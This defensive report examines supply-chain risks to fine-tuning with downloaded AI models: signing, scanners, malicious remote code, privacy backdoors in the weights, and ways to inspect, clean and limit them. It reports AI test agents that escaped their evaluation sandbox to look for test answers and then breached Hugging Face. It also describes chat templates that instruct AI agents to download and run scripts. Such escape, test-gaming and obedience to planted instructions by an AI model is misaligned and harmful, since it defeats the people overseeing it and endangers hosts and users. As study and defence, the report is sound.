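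Google tried a more automatic version on Kaggle, its hub for datasets and models. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes the prototype, in which publishers upload models as usual and Kaggle signs them in the background, using each uploader's Kaggle account as the identity. Kaggle then verifies the signature itself and shows the result on the model's page. OpenSSF says users would no longer have to guess whether a model came from Meta or from an account pretending to be Meta.

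Signing seems to be less advanced at Hugging Face. In 2025, Sigstore's developers proposed building it into the site. Hugging Face's *Changelog* (2026) for June does not list model signing, but it does list a related improvement that lets publishers upload from automated systems without storing a *token*, a password-like string that gives access to an account. Publishers can still put a signature file next to a model on any hub, because the signature is detached. Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, which Stokel-Walker mentions, might bring NGC's practice to the larger site, but a hospital downloading from it in late 2026 should expect many models to have no signature.

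Even where signatures exist, downloading and loading a model does not verify them. On NGC, verification is a separate step. In the Kaggle prototype, the hub verifies the signature, so the user has to trust the hub. OpenSSF recommends verifying a model when it reaches a hub, when someone deploys it, and when someone uses it as the starting point for another model, as the hospital does.

Experience with ordinary software suggests that it is hard to make checking routine. In *Package managers have an integrity problem*, Ryan (2026) tested 25 package managers, the programs that developers use to download shared code. Ryan simulated an attacker who had compromised a server and inserted malicious code into popular packages, but had no signing keys. Only Go's package manager verified signatures by default. Six others could do so if the user configured them, nine had missing or incomplete verification,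 and nine had no signatures to verify. Pip, which Nvidia's instructions use to install the verification tool, was among those with missing or incomplete verification. Nvidia suggests checking the tool's own hash, but a user who skips that step is relying on a tool that may have been tampered with.

### What scanners and safe file formats cover

A signature verifies who released the files. Hubs and users also have tools that check the files' contents, mostly to prevent a model from running malicious code when someone opens it. This was a serious problem with older model files, many of which used a Python format called pickle. A pickle file can contain instructions as well as numbers, and the computer carries out those instructions while loading the file.

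The safetensors format stores only numbers and a description of how to arrange them into *tensors*, the arrays that hold a model's weights. Düzgün explains that the safetensors loader also rejects any file that the declared tensors don't fill exactly, so a program can't be added at the end. GGUF, a format popular for running language models on personal computers, is more permissive because the programs that load it read the parts listed in the header and ignore whatever comes after the last tensor.

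Scanners search for suspicious instructions, known malware and similar signs, but they don't work out what the weights do. A model containing data traps can be a valid safetensors file, because the traps are ordinary numbers in ordinary places. Wen and colleagues make the same point about backdoors in general, writing that safe formats deal with the classic risks of opening an unknown file, while the weights themselves are "inscrutable for all practical purposes." The hospital can therefore conclude from a clean scan that loading the model is unlikely to infect its computers, but it learns nothing about what will happen to the notes during training.

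### The scan of 3.27 million repositories

Düzgün's scan of Hugging Face on November 26, 2026, published by the Malspark project, shows how much such tools can find and how narrow their search is. It looked for two kinds of tampering in GGUF files: extra data after the last tensor, and a malicious *chat template*, a small script that turns the conversation into the exact text the model reads. A chat template can add instructions that never appear in the chat window.

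Two accounts posted the five malicious models, all offered as "uncensored". One account, Mir2k, posted two of them, each with a Windows remote-control program attached to the end of the file. In the first, about half a megabyte of filler followed the program, so a scanner that read only the last few kilobytes would miss it. In the second, the attacker had compressed the program, which removed the patterns that antivirus software recognizes.

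Faisal (2026), in *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan*, dates the uploads to November 22 and 24. The attached programs did nothing at first. On November 26, Mir2k changed the chat templates so that the models would begin every answer with a command that extracted and started the hidden program when the user ran it. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT* (2026) gives 1,488 downloads for one model and 458 for the other. The remaining three models, from the account timdedid, had 482 downloads in total. When a user typed "What is", their templates instructed any AI agent with command-line access to download and run a script.

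Someone who examined a Mir2k template on November 25 and downloaded the model again two days later would have received something different under the same name. Recording the hashes of the examined version and refusing any other prevents this. Hashes also help to trace copies. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by November 29, but KIberblick's *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* (2026) found one of the timdedid files on another hub, Ollama, where its page showed 173 downloads. KIberblick identified the file without downloading the model, by requesting Ollama's list of file hashes and finding an exact match.

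Five malicious models among 3,273,389 repositories is less reassuring than it sounds, because Faisal's figures show that only 226,310 of the repositories, about 7%, contained GGUF files. The number of victims may also be lower than the number of downloads. More importantly for the hospital, the search did not examine the weight values, so it could not have found a privacy backdoor in them.

The finds partly support the claim that attackers work from the middle of the supply chain. Both attackers were little-known uploaders offering modified models. But neither wanted fine-tuning data, and attackers who want to infect a personal computer may not choose the same route as those who want a hospital's records.

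### Code that comes with the weights

Li and colleagues' attack recovered over 98% of the targeted secrets through program code, without needing to tamper with the weights. Some models need their own code because the standard loading libraries can't run their new designs. To load such a model, the user typically turns on the `trust_remote_code` option, and the publisher's code then runs on the user's machine as part of the model.

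Every training example passes through this malicious code. When the code finds a likely secret, it adds an extra training task to memorize that secret. The reported training loss leaves out this task, so the hospital's logs look normal. LoRA gives no protection, because the code can direct the extra training at whichever weights the hospital has chosen to train. Li and colleagues tested the attack on medical questions and answers with artificial secrets planted in the patients' messages, and it recovered every secret. In the paper's three main tests, the fine-tuned models scored less than 3% below clean ones on their normal task, though the drop reached 6.1% in one of the further tests. Training took 13.8% longer, which few users would notice without a clean run for comparison.

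The usual checks did not find the code. Four scanning tools, including one made specifically for model files, gave no alerts. Li and colleagues then had two AI models, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol, review the project 30 times in total, and neither identified the theft. The instructions described a routine safety review and did not mention backdoors, so a prompt that raised the possibility might have worked better. The one review printed in the paper rated the unusual handling of gradients as a high risk, but attributed it to poor engineering. It also praised the project for using safetensors and for checking the weights against a SHA-256 hash, both of which an attacker can include as easily as an honest publisher can.

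Neither an offline machine nor a *sandbox*, an isolated environment with limited access to the rest of the computer, would stop this attack, because it uses the same arithmetic the code has to perform. Basic isolation would still improve on current practice. Li and colleagues cite a study by Siddiq and others that found more than 45,000 repositories with automatically executed model code on five platforms, none of which sandboxed it.

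The more direct remedy is to use only model code maintained and reviewed by people independent of the publisher. For many common designs, the hospital can leave `trust_remote_code` off and load the publisher's weights into a widely used library's own version of the model, such as the one in Hugging Face's Transformers. Li and colleagues recommend turning the option off as the most direct defense. This rule limits the choice of models. Nearly half of the 60 popular models in their survey needed custom code, and thousands of models derived from these need it too. To use a new design, the hospital may have to wait until someone else writes a version of it, or pay a specialist to trace how data moves through the publisher's code. Li and colleagues concede that such tracing could expose the attack.

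A request to run custom code can be a warning sign. ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the security company JFrog found a fake fine-tuned Llama 3.2 whose configuration file pointed to a program for stealing passwords and keys. Standard libraries already support Llama 3.2, so a genuine copy would not have needed custom code. The same account posted another malicious model five hours later. Hugging Face displayed no warning on that model, although Hugging Face disabled all 13 repositories involved that day.

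Leaving the option off is not completely reliable either. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reported three flaws in Hugging Face's library for image-generating models that let a malicious repository run code on any machine that loaded it, despite the safeguard. The hospital therefore also needs to keep its loading software up to date.

### The July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face

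The intruders in the July 2026 breach were AI agents that had escaped from the environment where OpenAI was testing their hacking skills, to look for the answers to the test. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes Hugging Face's reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13. The agents got in through the system that processes uploaded datasets, collected passwords and keys, moved through the internal network and reached the systems that hold Hugging Face's source code.

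Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, reported no evidence of tampering with public models, datasets or hosted applications. The company also checked its published software packages and found them clean. It later reconstructed the incident and found that the only customer content the agents had accessed was five datasets, which appeared to be connected to the test.

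The worst breach of a model hub so far apparently did not alter the models. But the agents wanted test answers, and an intruder with similar access who wanted medical records might have tampered with them. Users also had to rely on Hugging Face's investigation of its own systems. If a publisher had signed its models with a key kept outside the hub, a hospital could have checked its copy the same day without waiting for the investigation. This is probably the strongest practical argument for signing from the events of 2026.

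### Five ways to receive a tampered model

The protection that signing gives the hospital depends on where the tampering happened and on whether the staff check the signature themselves or just look for a label on the hub. The table assumes that the real publisher signs its models.

| What went wrong | Staff verify the signature against an identity they already know | Staff look for a "signed" label on the hub |
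|---|---|---|
| Mistyped repository name | Caught | Missed if the impostor signs too |
| Altered re-upload | Caught | Missed if the re-uploader signs the copy |
| Hub breach | Caught if the signing key is outside the hub | Missed if the intruder can change the page |
| Stolen publisher key | Missed, though a public log may expose it later | Missed |
| Dishonest publisher | Missed | Missed |

Anyone with an account can sign a model, including an impostor who has registered a name one letter away from a famous one. The signature will be valid for the impostor's own identity. The OpenSSF tool exposes the fraud by making the user enter the identity they expect. If the staff copy that identity from the impostor's page, the check will succeed and give them a false reason to trust the model. They should get it from the publisher's own website or from earlier dealings with the publisher.

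**Altered re-upload.** Neither a tampered copy of a signed model nor an honestly modified one can pass verification as the original. Converting a model to GGUF, compressing it to fit smaller computers and fine-tuning it all change the files. A hospital that wants such a version can download the signed original and make the changes itself, or it has to trust whoever made them. Signing alone would not have protected the people who downloaded the Mir2k models, since Mir2k was open about being the uploader and could have signed them. They needed a rule against using models from strangers. Signatures make such a rule enforceable, but a hospital still has to adopt it.

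An intruder who replaces a model on the hub's servers can't produce the publisher's signature without the publisher's key. The protection is weaker if the hub does the signing, as in the Kaggle prototype. There the hub confirms the uploader's identity, so an intruder who controlled its login system might be able to get a valid signature for a tampered model. The public log would still record the signature.

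A thief with the publisher's private key can sign anything, and the hospital's check will succeed. A thief with only a credential for changing the publisher's Hugging Face account could replace the model, but could not sign the replacement if the publisher kept its signing key somewhere else. During the July incident, an agent found 14 publicly exposed credentials of this kind, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). If the hub signs every upload automatically, a thief with such a credential also gets a valid signature. Nesbitt (2026), in *Signing and Attestations Across Package Registries*, describes the same weakness in sites that distribute software.

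Nesbitt also describes a case that involved both kinds of theft. In December 2024, attackers compromised Ultralytics, a popular image recognition package. They released the first malicious versions through the project's own automated release process, and these came with valid *attestations*, signed statements about where a file came from. They uploaded later versions with a stolen token and no attestations, which helped investigators separate the two groups. A user who required attestations would have rejected the later versions but installed the earlier ones.

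**Dishonest publisher.** If the publisher built the backdoor, the hospital receives exactly the files the publisher meant to release, and every check succeeds. The signature identifies who released the model but not how they trained it. It could help establish responsibility after a leak, which may discourage a company with a reputation to lose, but it can't protect notes the hospital has already used for training. Wen and colleagues warn against assuming a model is safe just because it comes from a well-regarded source. A hospital that takes this seriously has to examine the weights or train in a way that limits what they can reveal.

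## The case for inspecting and cleaning the weights

Even if the publisher is dishonest, the hospital has the model on its own machine before any patient note goes into it, and can examine or alter the file for as long as it likes. People who favor inspection and cleaning argue that because a privacy backdoor in the weights is a set of numbers, an inspector may be able to find it, and a large enough change to the numbers will destroy it even if nobody has found it.

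Inspecting and cleaning the weights doesn't cover everything the hospital downloads. Li and colleagues put their attack in the model's code and didn't change the weights. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (2026) describes compromised training software that copies training samples into chosen weights as training begins, then blocks all updates to those weights so that training doesn't overwrite the copies. In both cases, the downloaded weights would pass any inspection because nothing is wrong with them.

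### The marks a data trap leaves

Feng and Tramèr edited their traps into the weights by hand, which left traces. The models they used have 12 *blocks*, groups of layers that run in sequence, and represent each token with 768 numbers. In the image model, the traps and their supporting parts took over the first three blocks and 320 of the 768 numbers.

| Mark | Where | Check that would show it |
|---|---|---|
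| Very large amplifying weights (500 to 1,000 in the small test network) | Just after the traps | Compare the largest weight in each layer with the typical one |
| Connections set to exactly zero | Eight later blocks of the image model | Count exact zeros by row and column |
| An attention layer that only averages | First and last blocks | Look for all-zero matrices, or watch the attention on sample inputs |
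| Units that almost never fire, then swamp the output | First block | Record activations on several thousand sample inputs |
| Original blocks moved to later positions | Middle of the model | Compare block by block with a trusted copy |
| Lower accuracy | Whole model | Fine-tune on a public task and compare with the genuine model |

The attention mark is probably the easiest to spot. An attention layer normally computes how much each token draws on every other token by multiplying two sets of numbers, called queries and keys. Feng and Tramèr set the weights that produce both to zero, so each token in a 50-token input gets exactly one fiftieth of the attention. Ordinary training almost never leaves a whole matrix at exactly zero. The hospital has to check for these zeros before it fine-tunes, because the first update makes them nonzero.

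The activation check needs more care. Feng and Tramèr set each trap to fire on about one input in 1,000, so a given trap has about a 5% chance of not firing on any of 3,000 similar inputs ($0.999^{3000} \approx 0.05$). It would stay inactive through many more if the samples don't resemble the data its maker expected. Untampered networks also contain units that rarely fire, so a unit is suspicious only if it also overrides everything else when it does.

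The genuine image model reached 95.0% accuracy on Caltech 101 after fine-tuning. A version with the same space cleared but no traps reached 91.3%, and the version with traps reached 82.6%. A hospital could notice a drop like that if it knew what the model should score, but it wouldn't know that for a new model from an unknown publisher.

Feng and Tramèr do not report testing whether any of these checks would catch their models. They kept the standard design where they could, since changing it might make the attack "too obvious". In BERT, however, they replaced one standard function with a ReLU for convenience. A hospital that loaded the weights into a library's own version of BERT would undo that change.

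In *When the Curious Abandon Honesty*, Boenisch, Dziedzic and colleagues (2021) discuss how detectable an earlier kind of trap is, one used in federated learning. The attacker rescales some of the model's weights, and stronger rescaling moves their distribution further from the bell curve a user might expect. They argue that a user who doesn't know how the model was trained still can't be certain that odd weights come from tampering. But the hospital doesn't need to be certain to turn down a model with an all-zero attention matrix and pick another.

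### Tampering by ordinary training

The attacks by Wen et al., Liu et al. and Zhang et al. change the weights through ordinary training, so they leave no zeroed blocks or giant amplifiers. An inspector would have to look for subtler signs. Research on such signs has studied behavior backdoors, with mixed results.

*Trojan Signatures in DNN Weights* (2021) reported that in backdoored image classifiers, the weights leading to the attacker's chosen class stood out from those of the other classes. Checking for this needed no data and very little computing. But *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (2019) had described a backdoored image model whose weights had almost the same distribution as the original's in every layer. *On Trojan Signatures in Large Language Models of Code* (2024) found no such outlier in models that read program code, even when the attacker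 had trained only the final layer, which should have made the effect strongest. The check is also unsuited to most privacy backdoors, because they have no chosen class.

In *PEFTGuard*, Sun, Cong and colleagues (2024) trained a neural network to detect backdoored adapters from their weights alone, without specifying which signs to look for. They assembled 13,300 LoRA adapters for this, some clean and some backdoored. The network was right 98% to 100% of the time in their main tests. The best older method they tried scored 88% on a classification task and 51% on a text-generation task, where guessing would give 50%.

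This is the best result for weight inspection so far, but it relied on thousands of labeled examples, and the backdoored adapters all gave wrong or toxic answers when triggered. To repeat it for privacy backdoors, someone would have to produce a large collection of tampered base models, each far bigger than an adapter.

An inspector who has a trusted copy of the model's ancestor can subtract its weights from the model's and study the difference. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses this difference to find behaviors that fine-tuning added, without seeing the fine-tuning data. According to *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), this method flags 56% to 100% of prompts that contain a trigger, with at most 1% false alarms, but only for behaviors that appear in the data used to calibrate it. The same 2026 paper introduces a method that recovers the trigger itself from the weight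 changes. This second method needs several clean fine-tuned versions of the same base for comparison, but no backdoored ones.

Comparing a model's weights before and after an edit can show where they changed without showing what the change does. *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?* (2026) had an AI model edit a backdoor directly into another model's weights, then compared the two versions. The edits were concentrated in the last attention layer, but the comparison could not establish how the backdoor worked. The hospital would have a harder job, because an honest publisher who trains a model on medical text also changes most of its weights.

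A hospital with a trusted ancestor of the suspect model could fine-tune the ancestor instead, so comparing the two models' weights is worthwhile mainly when the suspect model has a skill that the ancestor lacks. Comparison doesn't help if the original publisher built the backdoor, because then no clean ancestor exists.

### Auditing the base model for leaks

Instead of reading the weights, the hospital can test how the base model treats its notes. Liu and colleagues propose three measures that a suspicious user could take before fine-tuning:

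1. **Membership inference.** The hospital takes the notes it plans to train on and similar notes it will leave out, and checks whether the model's loss separates them. The score is the chance that a random note from the first group looks more like a member than a random note from the second, so 0.5 means no separation.
2. **Extractable text.** The hospital gives the model the beginning of each note and counts how often it produces the next ten tokens exactly.
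3. **Perplexity gap.** *Perplexity* is the exponential of the average loss per token, so a lower value means better prediction. The hospital subtracts the perplexity on the planned training notes from the perplexity on the others. A large positive gap suggests that the model already knows the training notes.

They expect a clean model to score 0.5 on the first measure, zero on the second and zero or less on the third. They then ran the audit on GPT-2 and their tampered versions of it. The tampered-model rows here are for the basic accelerated model, which had trained on similar text beforehand.

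| Text | Base model | Membership score | Extractable text | Perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enron emails | Clean | 0.513 | 3.6% | −3.7 |
| Enron emails | Tampered | 0.505 | 4.9% | −0.9 |
| PubMed abstracts | Clean | 0.501 | 0.05% | −0.07 |
| PubMed abstracts | Tampered | 0.507 | 0.29% | −0.10 |
| Penn Treebank | Clean | 0.483 | 0.57% | 6.5 |
| Penn Treebank | Tampered | 0.482 | 0.86% | 3.1 |

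On the Enron emails, the clean model's membership score is further from 0.5 than the tampered model's, and on the Penn Treebank, the clean model has the larger gap. Of the three measures, only the amount of extractable text is higher for the tampered model each time, and Liu and colleagues consider it the most consistent. But a hospital would need the clean model for comparison to notice the difference, because an extraction rate of 4.9% is hard to interpret alone when a clean model scores 3.6% on one kind of text and 0.05% on another.

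The tampered model passes because all three measures test for memorization of the hospital's notes, and the model has not yet been trained on them. The tampering affects how readily it will memorize them during fine-tuning.

Wen and colleagues' attack on language models is a partial exception, since their base model has already memorized the targeted records. A hospital that ran its notes through the suspect model and a clean one might find a few with unusually low loss on the suspect model. It would have to look at individual notes, because a few hundred targets among 100,000 would barely change the average loss. In the MIMIC-IV test, the tampering also lowered the loss on ordinary records, which would help hide the targets. Still, the check takes little compute and doesn't alter the weights.

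### Rehearsing with decoy data

The hospital can test for a model that leaks only after fine-tuning by rehearsing with decoy notes. It writes or buys the notes, plants canaries among them, and fine-tunes the suspect model with the same software and settings it plans to use for the real notes. It then attacks the fine-tuned model with every published method it can run. Ideally, it does the same with a base model it trusts and compares the results.

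A canary might be an invented patient with a random ten-digit record number. Liu and colleagues measure how far a model gives such a secret away by its *exposure*. The tester ranks all possible values by how likely the model finds them and computes

$$\text{exposure} = \log_2 |R| - \log_2(\text{rank})$$

where $|R|$ is the number of possible values. There are $10^{10}$ ten-digit numbers, so the exposure is about 33 if the model ranks the true number first. If it ranks the true number 1,000th, the exposure is about 23, which would still save an attacker nearly all of the guessing.

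A rehearsal can give a very clear result. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned clean and tampered copies of GPT-2 on the same text and attacked both. When they trained adapters on PubMed abstracts, the detection rate at 1% false alarms was 11.5% for the clean model and 92.3% for the tampered one. Their attack compares each record's loss with its loss under a second model, and the tampered base model worked very well as that second model. The hospital also has the base model, so it can run the attack at full strength.

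A high detection rate doesn't prove tampering, since fine-tuning all the weights of the clean GPT-2 on PubMed produced a rate of 90.2%. But a hospital whose decoys leak that badly shouldn't put the model online, whether or not the publisher tampered with it. A rehearsal can reveal a leak whatever its cause, while inspecting the weights can at best find the publisher's contribution. A rehearsal also tests the model's code and the training software, which weight inspection doesn't cover.

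Some backdoors respond only to inputs that the rehearsal doesn't contain. The single-record backdoor that Feng and Tramèr built reacts only to its target, so no decoy will trigger it. Wen and colleagues' attack is strongest on listed records but also exposes unlisted ones from the same collection, so realistic decoys might reveal it. Data traps activate on inputs like those their maker expected. If the decoys are similar enough to those inputs, the hospital can check directly for captured decoys. It has the weights from before and after training, so it can divide the changes unit by unit, as the attacker would.

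Zhang and colleagues' attack uses a trigger that a defender rehearsing it would not know. They tested this case by asking fine-tuned models for their training queries in natural language, without the attacker's exact wording. The tampered Qwen2.5-7B revealed 26.7% of the Dolly queries, compared with 4.6% for a clean model. A rehearsal would have caught that backdoor, but not the version they trained with a nonsense phrase as its trigger.

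The hospital could also repeat the tests on the real fine-tuned model before release, as Liu and colleagues advise. The weights would then contain the notes, but the model would still be inside the hospital. This time, the records an attacker targeted would be present if the attacker guessed right. The tests could still miss a backdoor if the hospital didn't know its trigger.

### Resetting part of the model

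The hospital can clean the weights without first finding anything wrong with them. The simplest method is *partial re-initialization*, which replaces some layers with random numbers or with the values from a clean copy, then relies on fine-tuning to repair the damage.

Resetting only the last layer doesn't affect data traps, which are in the first block and already rely on the victim adding a new, random last layer. Resetting the whole last block might weaken the traps, since that block carries their signals to the output, but Feng and Tramèr didn't test this.

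Resetting the first block would certainly remove the traps, but every later block depends on its output, so the hospital would lose much of what it downloaded the model for. Feng and Tramèr saw a similar loss when they cleared space for the traps. Their image model kept eight of its 12 blocks and performed poorly until they retrained it on ImageNet, a very large photo collection. BERT still worked without retraining, but only on the fairly easy task of sorting questions. A hospital with a few years of notes would have far less data for retraining than the model was first trained on.

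One measured trial of a partial reset on a privacy backdoor does exist, although its makers meant it to help the attacker. To make their tampered model look more normal, Liu and colleagues put its head, the part nearest the output, back to the clean version. These are the detection rates at 1% false alarms after fine-tuning:

| Text | Fine-tuning | Clean | Tampered | Tampered, head reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
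| Enron emails | LoRA | 3.1% | 17.4% | 8.8% |
| Enron emails | Full | 14.2% | 30.2% | 35.0% |
| PubMed abstracts | LoRA | 26.6% | 52.7% | 93.9% |
| PubMed abstracts | Full | 90.2% | 100.0% | 7.6% |
| Penn Treebank | LoRA | 36.7% | 98.0% | 36.4% |
| Penn Treebank | Full | 66.5% | 100.0% | 99.7% |

The reset lowered the detection rate in 11 of the 15 combinations of text and fine-tuning method tested. In nine, the reset model still leaked more than the clean one. The PubMed figures swing so far in both directions that the reset alone is unlikely to have caused the changes. On this evidence, a hospital can't count on resetting the head to prevent leaks.

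### Fine-tuning on harmless data

Another option is to train the backdoor away on harmless data before fine-tuning on the private notes. Zhang and colleagues reject this because their attack recovered more as the victim trained longer, with gains leveling off after seven or eight passes. But the extra training in that test used the private data itself, so the model was also memorizing more of the data the attacker wanted. The test didn't measure the effect of several passes over public text beforehand.

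In a second, closer test, they mixed 1,000 safety examples into the 5,000 Dolly ones. The average share of each reply that matched a true query rose from 29.8% to 33.9% for Qwen2.5-7B and fell from 43.3% to 39.8% for Llama3.1-8B, so the safety examples made little difference. Experience with behavior backdoors is also discouraging, since the one in *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* survived many passes of fine-tuning.

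Data traps may be more vulnerable, because each works only once. If the hospital fine-tuned first on public medical notes and then on its own, many traps would already be full of public text. If each trap fires on one input in 1,000, 5,000 suitable notes would set off more than 99% of them. Some would fail to shut, and traps tuned to the hospital's own style of note might not fire at all. Feng and Tramèr didn't try this, so it is a guess based on how the traps work.

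### Pruning

*Pruning* deletes weights or whole units that seem to contribute little. It looks well suited to removing data traps, since a unit that is inactive on nearly all inputs is an obvious candidate for deletion. But nobody appears to have published a trial of pruning, merging or distillation against a privacy backdoor, so the evidence for all three comes from related problems.

For pruning, the closest evidence on privacy comes from an untampered model. *Prune the Leaky Neurons* (2026) fine-tuned Gemma-2-2B on ai4Privacy, then removed the units that seemed to hold personal details. The detection rate at 1% false alarms fell from 44.7% to between 5.7% and 11.0%, depending on how many units were removed. Removing the same number of units at random lowered it only to between 17.5% and 31.6%. A competing method reduced the leakage further but ruined the model. Because this kind of pruning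 happens after the model has been trained on the private data, it could make the model safer to query, but it isn't a way to clean a downloaded model before fine-tuning.

*Towards Merging-conditional Backdoor Unalignment against Large Language Models* (2026) offers evidence from a behavior backdoor that stays dormant until someone merges the model with others. Pruning the tampered model before merging largely removed the backdoor, but fine-tuning activated it early.

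### Merging with other models

*Merging* averages the suspect model's weights with those of one or more others:

$$\theta' = \frac{1}{n}\left(\theta_{\text{suspect}} + \theta_1 + \dots + \theta_{n-1}\right)$$

Averaging the weights of several models might dilute a backdoor if the models share their useful skills but not their backdoors. Averaging generally works only between models that have the same architecture and are derived from the same original model.

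Merging the model with another by averaging their weights would probably break a data trap. Averaging an amplifying weight of 1,000 with an ordinary 0.02 still leaves about 500, but averaging a zeroed connection with 0.02 gives 0.01, and the trap relies on thousands of such connections staying at zero. Feng and Tramèr found their construction fragile enough that a single bad update could ruin it. Because of this fragility, the merged model might stop working altogether.

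Merging has worked well against behavior backdoors. Sun and colleagues tested a variant called fine-mixing on a backdoored Llama-2-7B that classified film reviews. This method mixes the suspect weights with the original clean ones, then fine-tunes on a little clean data, in this case 2,500 reviews per class. The backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to 7.2%, and accuracy on normal reviews was 96.12%. The method comes from *Fine-mixing* (2022), which tested it on BERT with as few as 64 clean sentences. In those earlier tests, neither plain fine-tuning nor pruning followed by fine-tuning removed the backdoors with so little loss of accuracy.

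Zhang and colleagues argue that merging isn't applicable to their attack because it requires either the clean data behind the publisher's training or a clean model trained on that data, and the victim has neither. They didn't test it, and the methods in the papers they cite require less. Arora, He and colleagues (2024), in *Here's a Free Lunch*, average the suspect model with others from public hubs, which can contain backdoors as long as these differ from the suspect model's. Fine-mixing needs the original weights and a small clean dataset.

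Whether the hospital can meet these lighter conditions depends on who the attacker is. In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the tampered models started from public Qwen and Llama models. A hospital that received such a model from a re-uploader could download the original, merge the two, and very possibly weaken the backdoor. If the original publisher built the backdoor into the first release, every model that others fine-tuned from it may carry the same backdoor, in which case averaging them would not weaken it. The objection holds against a dishonest original publisher, the case Zhang and colleagues had in mind, but it does not apply to every use of their attack.

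Their argument against *unlearning*, which trains a model to stop responding to a trigger, is stronger. The defender has to know the trigger first, and here it can be any phrase. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) removes the common need for a clean model. It trains the backdoored model to respond to inputs containing the trigger as a frozen copy of itself responds to the same inputs without it. But the defender still has to identify the trigger first. The hospital might be able to read the trigger out of the weights, as in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, if it had clean relatives of the model. Nobody has shown that this works for a trigger that prompts a model to repeat its training data.

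### Distilling into a clean model

In *distillation*, the hospital trains a base model it trusts (the *student*) to imitate the outputs of the suspect model (the *teacher*) on public text. It then deletes the teacher and fine-tunes the student on its notes. The student receives none of the teacher's weights, so a hand-built data trap has no obvious way to reach it.

Behavior backdoors sometimes pass from teacher to student. In *Pay Attention to the Triggers*, De Muri, Vero and colleagues (2025) found that most earlier backdoors did not, but they built one that does by making its trigger out of words that are common in distillation data. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (2026) reports that backdoors that make a model refuse requests passed only weakly to students trained on the teacher's written answers, and much more strongly to students trained to copy its output probabilities.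 Training on written answers is therefore safer for the hospital, though it passes on less of the teacher's skill.

The prompts need as much care as the teacher. In *Inherited or Learned?*, Sumit, Rahman and colleagues (2026) put a trigger into 5% of the prompts and also trained comparison students on the same data without a teacher. Comparison students from the Llama and Gemma families learned one form of the backdoor from the 150 poisoned examples alone. A hospital that distilled with a dataset recommended by the publisher could reintroduce the backdoor this way. Sumit and colleagues advise auditors to compare teacher and student on the same inputs, and to include a student trained without the teacher.

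Distillation takes more resources than the other methods, and it makes sense only if the teacher can do something the trusted student can't. It may also do little against the accelerated models of Liu and colleagues. Their basic version has no mechanism beyond extra training on text like the victim's, so a student that learned medical writing equally well from such a teacher would probably memorize the hospital's notes about as quickly.

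## The case for limiting what is trained and who can query the result

A privacy backdoor can leak the hospital's notes only if training stores information about them in the weights and an outsider can read that information. Supporters of limiting training and access argue that restricting what training stores and what outsiders can read limits the leak, even if someone tampered with the base model. The hospital controls both, so it doesn't need the publisher's cooperation or a way to detect tampering.

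The same limits help when the publisher is honest. Wen and colleagues planted invented personal records in the training data, and an attacker found 24.2% of them even with a clean base model. The hospital therefore has to deal with such leaks whichever base model it uses.

### What freezing the base model prevents

A data trap stores a record by changing its own weights, and the attacker reads the record by comparing those weights before and after training. If the hospital freezes the base model, the weights don't change and the comparison reveals nothing. The trap also can't shut, because shutting depends on the same update. It would keep overriding the model's answer whenever it received a suitable input, and staff might well notice.

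Feng and Tramèr tested their traps only with full fine-tuning and left LoRA open. The arithmetic suggests that LoRA would leave a trap with little to store. Suppose the hospital applies LoRA to the very matrix that holds the trap. The trap's output and its first update are then

$$h = \max\big(0,\; (w + \beta A)\,x + b\big), \qquad \Delta\beta = -\eta\, g\,(Ax)^{\top}$$

where $\beta$ is the trap's row of the LoRA matrix $B$ and starts at zero. At rank 8, $Ax$ is a list of eight numbers, so the update keeps eight numbers computed from an input that may have 4,096. LoRA doesn't normally train the bias, so the attacker also has nothing to divide by. Eight numbers might still be enough to pick one word out of a known vocabulary, if later updates didn't overwrite them, but no published attack appears to do this to a victim who trains alone.

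Freezing part of the model does not stop the single-record backdoor that Feng and Tramèr also built. When the target is in the data, the weights that change are in the new final layer, which the hospital has to train even if it freezes everything else. In one set of tests, Feng and Tramèr froze the rest of the model because this made the backdoor simpler to design.

### How much LoRA lowers the detection rate

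Wen and colleagues measured how well their membership attack works when the victim chooses a training method that uses fewer computing resources. The figures are for GPT-Neo-125M and the ai4Privacy records. *QLoRA* is LoRA with the frozen base model stored at low precision, here 8 or 4 bits per weight. *Neftune* trains all the weights but adds random noise to the numbers that represent each word, to discourage memorization.

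| Fine-tuning method | Detection rate at 1% false alarms, clean | Tampered | Loss on ordinary text afterwards, clean / tampered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 4.9% | 87.4% | 3.19 / 3.19 |
| Neftune | 4.8% | 72.5% | 3.19 / 3.19 |
| LoRA | 2.0% | 32.6% | 3.31 / 3.38 |
| 8-bit QLoRA | 1.8% | 6.5% | 3.35 / 3.43 |
| 4-bit QLoRA | 1.6% | 4.9% | 3.36 / 3.43 |

LoRA cut the tampered model's leakage rate by more than half, but the model still leaked more than six times as much as a clean one with full fine-tuning. QLoRA did far better, and at 4 bits the tampered model leaked no more than a clean one with full fine-tuning. This may be because rounding the base model's weights weakens the tampering, but Wen and colleagues didn't test that explanation. All these results come from one very small model, so they may not hold for a model fifty times the size.

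The low QLoRA rates also depend on the strict threshold. With the tampered 8-bit model, the attack still ranked a random member above a random non-member 84% of the time. An attacker who could tolerate more false alarms would learn a good deal.

*Linear probing*, a common shortcut in image models, trains only the final layer. On ImageNet, it gave a detection rate of 2.4% with a clean CLIP model and 32.4% with a tampered one, compared with 18.8% and 50.3% under full fine-tuning.

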